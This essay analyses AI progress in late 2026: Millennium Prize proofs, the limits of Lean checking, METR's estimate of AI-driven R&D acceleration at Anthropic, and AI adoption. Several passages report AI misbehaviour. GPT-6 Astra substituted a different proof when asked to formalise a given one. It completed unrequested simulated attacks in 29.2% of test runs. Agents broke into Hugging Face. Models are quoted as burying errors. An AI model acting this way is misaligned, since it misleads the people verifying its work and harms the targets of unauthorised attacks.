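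This proof also builds on human work, a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". His remark is perhaps the best statement of the ordinary-technology reading, in which the model supplied scarce labour for a plan that people already had. Witten thinks the second part of the problem, which has no such plan, is "pretty far off".

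Even so, nobody could have hired nine more mathematicians like Balaban, whereas OpenAI can run thousands of copies of a model that does this work. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it released 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes result. Many have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. It later announced a proof, in any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which is about rotating an infinitely thin needle. It also announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about the limits of algorithms.

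Mathematicians are struggling to keep up. At a Royal Society meeting in October, many complained that AI companies publish almost impenetrable papers and withhold details of new results (*OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

### What a Lean check leaves open

A successful Lean check establishes that a theorem is true, provided that the code states it correctly. It doesn't establish that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a simple example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

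p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. They asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra instead returned a correct proof with the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took that as a check of the original argument would have been misled.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. The paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version uses m + 5. The Lean version therefore proves a weaker estimate, by a different method. This doesn't refute the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, but the paper needs the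 same peer review as any other.

That review was still not complete by December. In September, the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink said in Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the 166-page paper. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, citing the BBC, reported in December that the paper had still not been verified with the same confidence as the Riemann proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) describes the problem only as "apparently" settled, and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still refers to "claims" but calls the Riemann proof "formally verified".

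| Result | What people contributed | State of checking by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | The underlying method, the choice of problem and direction of the agents | Lean accepts the proof; the paper differs from it and awaits full review |
| Navier–Stokes without a force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November) | Two mathematicians worked with AI | In late November, outsiders still lacked a data file they needed to check a key step |
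| Riemann hypothesis | The approach and early steering | Independent groups have certified the Lean proof; people don't yet understand it fully |
| Yang–Mills, existence only | The underlying programme | Five physicists accept the Lean proof |

The prize rules require two years in print and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the institute won't settle any of these cases soon.

### Biology and computer security

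The best-publicised discovery in biology is much harder to assess. In September, Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. But a research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* If so, the discovery is at most a joint one, and it fits well with the ordinary reading that Claude assisted specialists.

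A related dispute concerns Navier–Stokes. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on similar problems with Alpöge and kept drafts in Codex. He questioned whether OpenAI's models had drawn on them, which outsiders can't check as easily as they can check a proof. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work. It conceded in its original announcement that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but it later said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts.

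In computer security, Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra on a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra completed an attack that the testers hadn't requested in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. That is a large increase for two models released about two months apart, but a simulation can't show how often an attack would succeed against a real, defended network.

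In July, AI agents built on OpenAI's technology broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, consider this a "gross failure of security governance" by OpenAI and not a sign of emerging superintelligence. They may well be right about the cause, but the breach also required agents capable of carrying it out.

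In a randomised trial in a biology laboratory, however, novices who could use mid-2025 AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the work than novices who had only the internet. The trial predates every model discussed above, so it can't show how much those models would help. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with the models of 2026.

### Why success clusters where answers are checkable

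Most of these achievements are in fields where a computer can quickly check whether an attempt has worked. Lean accepts or rejects a proof, and an attack on a computer either gains access or fails. Quick checking makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning and lets users discard failed attempts.

Discarding failures matters most when they are common. Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts at a problem and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. About ten will be right, and a perfect checker will find them. Now suppose a human reviewer has to read all 10,000 instead, and recognises every right answer but mistakenly approves 1% of the wrong ones. The reviewer will approve the ten right answers along with about 100 wrong ones, so only about 9% of the approved answers will be right.

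Real reviewers have a harder job, because models' mistakes can be difficult to spot. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Scientific American that models "are not very honest". They may overstate a known result they cite, or bury a crucial error in a tedious calculation.

It isn't clear how much automatic checking contributed to the Navier–Stokes search itself. OpenAI says the agents had their solution before Astra translated it into Lean. The agents may have relied on skills the model learned from checkable problems in training. If so, some of those skills might carry over to work that a computer can't check.

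Checking is hard for different reasons in law, management and laboratory work. A lawyer can quickly look up whether a cited case exists, but may wait months to learn whether an argument persuades a judge. A manager who reorganises a department never finds out what would have happened otherwise. A biologist can get an answer by experiment, but slowly. A laboratory that can run 50 experiments a week would take almost four years to test 10,000 of a model's suggestions.

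AI can be useful in fields such as law, medicine and materials science without producing anything like the mathematical results of 2026. A model might draft contracts or suggest experiments well, but human review would still be the bottleneck. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean, the software that checks mathematical proofs, so no program there can certify an answer that nobody can explain.

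### Has AGI or the singularity arrived?

The singularity is the point at which AI improves itself too quickly for people to keep up. According to The Week, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, think we have reached it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put humanity at its "foothills". All three run companies that sell AI, but commercial interest doesn't fully explain their views, since Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, calls talk of the singularity "made up".

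Gary Marcus objects that none of the people making the claim has defined it. He thinks AI fails the usual tests anyway, because people can still switch it off and companies that boasted of replacing workers with AI have quietly rehired them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute that prediction if human-level intelligence includes abilities that mathematics doesn't need.

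Others point out that current models don't keep learning as they work. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has put AGI about a decade away, partly for this reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement, but compares using today's AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it carries over little from one job to the next beyond what it or its users write down. The Navier–Stokes agents got around this for a few days by exchanging 2.7 million messages, whereas an employee can keep getting better at a job over several years.

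Noah Smith grants AI's superhuman ability and still finds the world little changed. He writes that AGI "is certainly here", but that people live much as before, with no significant disruption to employment and only decent productivity growth. He and Marcus therefore largely agree about the economy, yet one says AGI has arrived and the other denies it. Much of their dispute is about definitions:

| What "arrived" could mean | The evidence in late 2026 |
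|---|---|
| AI outperforms experts on some very hard intellectual problems | Yes, mainly where answers are easy to check |
| AI matches people at everything they can do with their minds | No; Riemer and Peter call it "hopeless" at some tasks any child can do |
| AI learns a job as an employee does | No, or only through notes and other workarounds |
| AI improves itself faster than people can follow | Disputed |
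| AI changes the economy as the industrial revolution did | No sign of it yet |

The mathematical results are weak evidence for the last of these. Quanta Magazine expects no immediate practical consequences from the Navier–Stokes blowup, because real fluids are made of molecules. Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills proof will change how physicists work.

There is also a factual disagreement about how much additional intelligence can achieve. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, suspects that intelligence has diminishing returns. He compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes little difference. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about geopolitical forecasting assumes that people are already close to the limit there, because so much of the outcome is random. The investor Clifford Sosin adds that a smarter reasoner can fill the gaps between known facts but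 "doesn't produce new facts". Mathematics can't settle this disagreement, because proving a theorem requires no new observations, so election forecasts would be a better test.

Smith thinks AI could transform the economy even if Chollet is right, because computers have other advantages over people. Companies can run as many copies of a model as their chips allow. OpenAI, for example, ran 10,000 agents. AI might also exploit patterns in nature or society that are too complex for people to grasp, and learn the small tricks that skilled workers never write down. His example is an American rare-earth refinery that records everything its workers do, so that AI can suggest small improvements and learn from the results. Each suggestion would need a trial in a working plant, which takes far longer than a Lean check.

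## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

A model that helps its developers find a better way to train models also improves its successors, which can then help more. Solving a famous mathematics problem doesn't make a model more capable in this way. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, would set AI apart from most earlier technologies. A better solar panel, for example, doesn't help engineers design the next one. The nearest precedent is computing. Engineers have long used each generation of computers to design the next, but people still had to come up with the ideas.

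The mathematician I. J. Good thought such a loop could continue until machines vastly exceeded human intelligence, and called this an intelligence explosion. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the main question as the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much more intelligent a machine becomes when it uses its intelligence to improve itself.

### How strong the loop has to be

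Economists often describe research with a formula in which more effort brings faster progress, but ideas get harder to find as a field advances:

g = θ · R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of the technology and g is its yearly growth rate. R is research input, which includes both researchers and their computers. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find, and θ is a constant.

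In an ordinary industry, R depends on budgets. If AI does some of the research, R also rises with A. Suppose R = X · A^s, where X stands for the people and chips a company pays for and s measures how much better AI adds to research input. Then

g = θ · X^λ · A^(λs − β)

If λs is greater than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner, even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. The loop's strength is therefore r = λs/β, and acceleration sustains itself when r is above 1. The table shows both cases for β = 1, with X fixed and a first doubling of A that takes 12 months:

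| | r = 1.5 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 48 months |

In the strong case, the formula reaches infinity after 41 months. Something it leaves out, such as the time an experiment takes, would limit progress before then.

A weak loop still matters if budgets keep growing. When a company doubles its research input, better AI eventually adds r further doublings, those add r² more, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − r), so a loop with r = 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of progress for good without exploding. A doubled pace alone therefore doesn't prove that an explosion has begun.

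### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

For a long time, outsiders could judge whether AI was speeding up its own development only from public models and what AI companies chose to disclose. The best evidence now comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

The METR team spent 12 August to 29 October at Anthropic and did the work of two or three full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training methods, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict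 reviewed that member's work.

METR's main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR wrote that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

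Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR does the analysis, and is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later growth look too steep, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

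After weighing all the evidence, including what it couldn't publish, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its staff disagreed, and this estimate is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

#### What 80% of the acceleration means

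METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. This is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research or of all progress. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

| New pace (old pace = 1) | Extra pace due to AI | Pace without AI | Speed-up from AI |
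|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.24 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role when progress began to accelerate in late 2025, and that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since. New methods can also speed up progress without AI speeding up its own development, as Epoch AI found for the reasoning models of 2024.

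METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, didn't cause the acceleration. Steady growth in compute can explain steady progress, but not a change of pace. Public estimates support METR's conclusion. Anthropic put its earlier rate of progress at 13.6 points a year, and 1.9 times that is about 26, an increase of about 12 points. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 7 to 11 points, as the Llama models suggest, the yearly growth factor for compute would have had to be at least 13 times larger than normal. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who modelled Anthropic's productivity in July, puts normal growth at threefold a year, so compute would have had to grow at least 40-fold or so in a year.

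#### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR is not allowed to describe key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, or the details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

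Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day of publication. He argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, and called the details commercially sensitive, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis in the coming weeks.

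In August, Anthropic had a reason to understate how much AI was speeding up its progress, even though readers might suspect a company about to sell shares of exaggerating. Its safety policy commits it to costly security measures if AI helps it make two years of progress in one. Its public risk report put the effect of AI below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the policy's threshold.

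Anthropic has since conceded that it has crossed the threshold, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. She says the company states this in the latest filing for its stock market debut, based on its current pace and on what it expects from its next models.

### One jump or a steeper line

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the benchmark data differently. According to Rodriguez, Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

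Anthropic's published figures make this plausible. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend line, about what a training run three to seven times larger would add. Subtracting those points from the year's 26-point gain leaves about 20, or 1.5 times the old rate. Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic released later, was only 1 point above the old line.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that METR didn't rely mainly on the benchmark scores. He says they are the part of its case that Anthropic let it publish, and that METR took the doubling more seriously after seeing the rest. The redacted evidence may give METR good reason to believe in the doubling, but other people can't check it, so they can reasonably be less confident than METR and give Ord's figure more weight.

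The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found. A better test will be possible when Anthropic releases models as strong as its internal ones. If a point on Anthropic's index is worth about as much as a point on Epoch AI's public index, Anthropic is gaining roughly a point a month on the public trend, and the release should push the public index clearly above its trend line. If the public index stays on the line, Anthropic was probably catching up with its competitors rather than speeding up the whole field.

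Even a true doubling on the index might not be a doubling in usefulness. METR's reasons why the acceleration may be overestimated include the index's focus on checkable tasks and the possibility that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The index can also underestimate acceleration. Rodriguez points out that growth in AI's mathematics scores has hardly sped up, although models began solving Millennium Prize Problems during the same period.

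### The case that the loop is weak

Ramez Naam argued in September, two months before METR's report, that no intelligence explosion is imminent. He relies largely on OpenAI's tests of AI agents on its own research tasks, where he puts the 80% time horizon at about 16 minutes. This estimate is consistent with OpenAI's more impressive-sounding figure of 46% success on tasks of two to four hours. A success curve of the kind METR uses could pass through 80% at 16 minutes, 50% at about two hours and 20 minutes, and 46% at three hours.

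METR's findings support Naam's description of what AI can do alone. According to KSL, METR found that AI can't yet make major contributions to the central parts of training entirely by itself. Anthropic's researchers saw only "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

AI could still be having a significant effect on the pace of research. A researcher who can hand over many 15-minute jobs a day can try ideas that weren't worth the trouble before. Rodriguez reports that one Anthropic employee described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". If METR is right, this sort of assistance has produced most of the acceleration.

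Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. That argument is now much weaker, at least for Anthropic. It was a fair reading of the public record, and Epoch AI's index was still on its trend in September. But he couldn't see Anthropic's unreleased models, and METR's estimate would be lower without them.

His estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself holds up better. In the model above, that corresponds to an r of 0.1 to 0.2, which would eventually speed up progress 1.1- to 1.25-fold. METR's low case, a 1.2-fold speed-up, is consistent with that. Its central case of 1.7-fold is too high, since a lasting speed-up of that size would require an r of about 0.4, which is still less than half of what an explosion needs.

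The comparison assumes that the speed-up has settled at its present level, and nobody knows whether it has. A loop with r above 1 would also pass through a doubled pace as it accelerated. Researchers would need to see whether the speed-up keeps growing to tell such a loop from a speed-up that has settled. METR saw some evidence that certain growth rates had risen further in recent months.

#### More money for each step

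The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but argue that each unit of progress has cost more than the last, according to Noahpinion's summary. They also estimated an economic model of AI speeding up its own development and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Since late 2024, the record on Epoch AI's index has risen about 14 points a year, while the cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Each point therefore costs about 3.5 times as much in training as it did a year earlier. Steady progress that needs ever more research input means that β in the formula is above zero.

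That is evidence for one half of the condition. An explosion is still possible if better AI adds to research input faster than ideas get harder to find. We can't infer much about whether it will from the research input that past progress required, because AI did hardly any of that research. The past year at Anthropic may even be an exception to the pattern. If METR is right, progress doubled without any faster growth in training compute, though Anthropic presumably also spent much more on running AI agents.

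Naam expects the rising need for money and chips to limit how much AI can speed up its own development. METR found no evidence of a significant shortage of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it isn't confident in the result. Anthropic redacted the details, so outsiders can't judge whether METR's search was thorough. Twelve months is also too short to rule out the kind of limit Naam expects.

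In a later post, Naam argued that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. The formula represents this effect with λ. If λ were 0.5, the 10,000 agents in the Navier–Stokes search would have contributed only as much as 100 agents with no duplicated work.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Writing code is only part of research, so Kwa tried to calculate how much more a researcher achieves overall. In his simplest model, the speed-up is

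U = M^b

where M is the increase in code and b is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and b = 0.5, U is about 2.8. The answer changes surprisingly little if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If AI made coding enormously faster but researchers had little use for extra code, they would spend their time on other things, and the total would still be 2.75 to 2.9 over a broad range of assumptions.

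A company needs computing power as well as researchers, so its progress speeds up by less. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With the same computing power, researchers must become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace. The table applies this formula to Kwa's estimates and to Anthropic employees' own:

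| Assumption | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code, no help with other work | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| The same, with other work 1.3 times faster | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| AI code is 1.8 times as long-winded, and AI helps most with minor code | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Median answer in a staff survey, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

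The first two rows are close to METR's estimate, but partly by luck. Kwa compares 2026 with years when AI helped little, whereas METR's baseline runs to October 2025, by which time Anthropic's staff already used AI heavily.

Some of the new code may also be worth very little. Tom Cunningham, who also works at METR, uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people would never have bothered to do by hand. Kwa's examples include a web page that displays a project's dependencies, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. He thinks the extra length of the code and the barely useful code could each bring researchers' true speed-up below 2x, but he still considers about 2.5x reasonable. He stresses that colleagues disagree with him.

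The staff polls deserve less weight. They were quick polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and METR called the results very weak evidence. If researchers were 12 times as productive, the formula would give nearly a fourfold speed-up, which is above METR's high case. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, partly for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

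People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that a newer trial gave an unreliable result. Many programmers now refuse to take part because they might have to work without AI, and those who benefit most are probably the most likely to refuse. The 2025 slowdown is therefore poor evidence about the tools of 2026, but still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

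### Research that AI leads

Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude leads under human supervision. It reported that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by its own models. According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolates that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

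Such forecasts depend heavily on the assumed curve, because more than one curve fits the two published shares. A share can't keep growing 26-fold every six months. If it rises by the same number of percentage points instead, it will be about 51% in February 2027. If the odds that Claude leads a given piece of work keep multiplying at the same rate, the share will be about 92% by then.

The share also doesn't measure speed. By Amdahl's law, if the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. For the overall speedup to reach METR's central estimate, AI must also speed up much of the work that people still lead.

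The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects a much larger speedup once AI matches the best human researchers. He argues that AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and the ability to combine ideas from neighbouring fields, and both have checkable results. He says models already work about 10 times as fast as people and don't sleep, so each automated researcher could do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human.

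Under Greenblatt's formula, researchers who worked 50 times as fast would make research 8.6 times faster if computing power stayed the same. The gain might be smaller if every idea had to wait for a large experiment. The comparison with mathematics is also imperfect, because a computer can check a proof completely, while a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. The only sure test is an expensive training run.

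Judging which results matter is another obstacle. Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to generalize from, and Opus 4.8 is weaker than the models METR examined inside Anthropic. But the outcome fits METR's finding that AI mostly assists researchers rather than replacing them.

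### Ahead of AI 2027 on one measure

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the pace of AI research doesn't double until early 2027. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic reached that pace a few months earlier. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year, and now says he was seriously wrong. Shlegeris puts the chance that AI companies build superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Both were reacting to METR's report, so their new forecasts don't independently support its findings.

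Real models are still far from completing the months-long tasks that *AI 2027* has them doing by late 2026, which account for much of the faster research in the scenario. At Anthropic, research seems to have sped up while people still run it and AI does the shorter pieces. *AI 2027* may therefore have been roughly right about when the first doubling would happen but wrong about how. The much larger speed-ups it forecasts for later still depend on AI doing long research projects by itself.

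## Adoption, productivity and the markets

Researchers at Anthropic can put a new model to work on the day it finishes training, but a hospital or a tax office can't. The view that AI's effects will spread slowly depends on this difference. Narayanan and Kapoor give a detailed account of what causes the delay, and the economic data of 2026 fit much of it. But most of these data also fit a simpler explanation, that AI isn't yet good enough at most work to have large effects.

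### From a model to the economy

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay separates invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, the development of products that use them. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which use spreads, and firms, laws and social norms may have to change before it can. In slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan divides the path into four stages:

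| Stage | Example | How researchers measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps | Models can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | People who make simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Firms, laws and norms have to change |

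A benchmark record is progress only in the first stage. Narayanan's example is the bar exam. AI can pass it, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

Safety concerns slow AI adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply by the team behind *AI 2027*, quotes the main examples from the essay it responds to. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could only gradually put them into harder traffic to collect more data. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use.

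Organisations and laws can hold a technology back even when it works. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points to air traffic control, which still uses mid-20th-century technology. Gains can also cancel out. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many arguments, neither is better off and the judge has more to read.

Radiology is Narayanan's best case. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says nobody has identified a skill advantage radiologists have over AI that would explain this growth, and suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

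### Electric motors in old factories

The standard precedent for slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines, which had to stand where the belts could reach them. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old layout.

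Factories began using electric power in the 1880s, but the better arrangement, a small motor on each machine, took decades to catch on. It let owners place machines in the order of the work and switch off the idle ones. Newport's *On the Dynamo and Email* describes this delay, drawing on a paper by the economist Paul David. David and Gavin Wright later estimated that trend productivity growth rose from 1.5% a year between 1899 and 1914 to 5.1% between 1919 and 1929.

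An economist in 1910 could therefore have concluded from the statistics that electric motors hardly mattered, even though they had worked well since the 1890s.

The economic gains from steam power also came slowly. The IMF (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that they reached the British economy only after 1830, because steam-powered industries were at first a small part of it. If an industry produces 2% of a country's output and starts growing 10 percentage points faster, the whole economy grows only 0.2 points faster.

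These cases show that a capable technology can have little effect on the statistics for decades. But a useless technology would have no effect either, so a small effect isn't evidence that a technology is capable. The economist Krugman thinks electrification is a good comparison, but he gives equal weight to the great productivity boom after the Second World War, which didn't come from radical new technologies, and to the boom that computers brought in the 1990s and 2000s, which ended disappointingly early. So large gains can come from ordinary improvements, and a radical technology may bring only a short burst of growth.

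### Why AI might spread faster

AI Futures Project argues in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor that they look only at cautious institutions, while the boldest users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals spend years choosing a sepsis tool, but individual doctors can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap is so large that the two surveys probably measured different habits. Neither figure measures how often doctors changed a treatment because of a chatbot's answer.

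Another reply is that adopting AI takes less reorganisation than adopting electric motors did. AI is general enough, and similar enough to a person, that a lawyer can use it much as she would use a paralegal. Software agents may also do some of the reorganising, which motors could not. Copies of Claude rewrote Bun in 11 days, although testing took weeks longer. But agents still can't repeal regulations or renegotiate union contracts.

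The most important reply for the wider dispute is that *AI 2027* depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. Slow adoption in hospitals would not delay the scenario, because AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products. METR's finding that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic makes this reply stronger than it was in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that limits outside the AI companies would still apply, but concede in a footnote to *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

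#### What both camps accept

In November 2025, the two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand tasks to AI gradually, as they come to trust it and build what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed.

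Both camps thought AI could saturate most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. They also said they wouldn't be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. So for the next few years, neither record benchmark scores nor failed flight bookings will favor one side over the other.

One of their shared expectations, that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, already looks doubtful. The mathematical results of 2026 came close to independent discovery, although people still steered the work.

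The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* notes that before ChatGPT, most people would have considered even a transformation over decades quite quick.

### Who uses AI, and what comes of it

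*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* disputes the often-cited claim that ChatGPT's early growth proves AI is spreading at record speed. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but a year later it had apparently only reached 200 million. Meta's social network Threads started at least as fast and became "something of a dud". Narayanan and Kapoor insist that deployment is different from diffusion. A company can make a new ability available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day.

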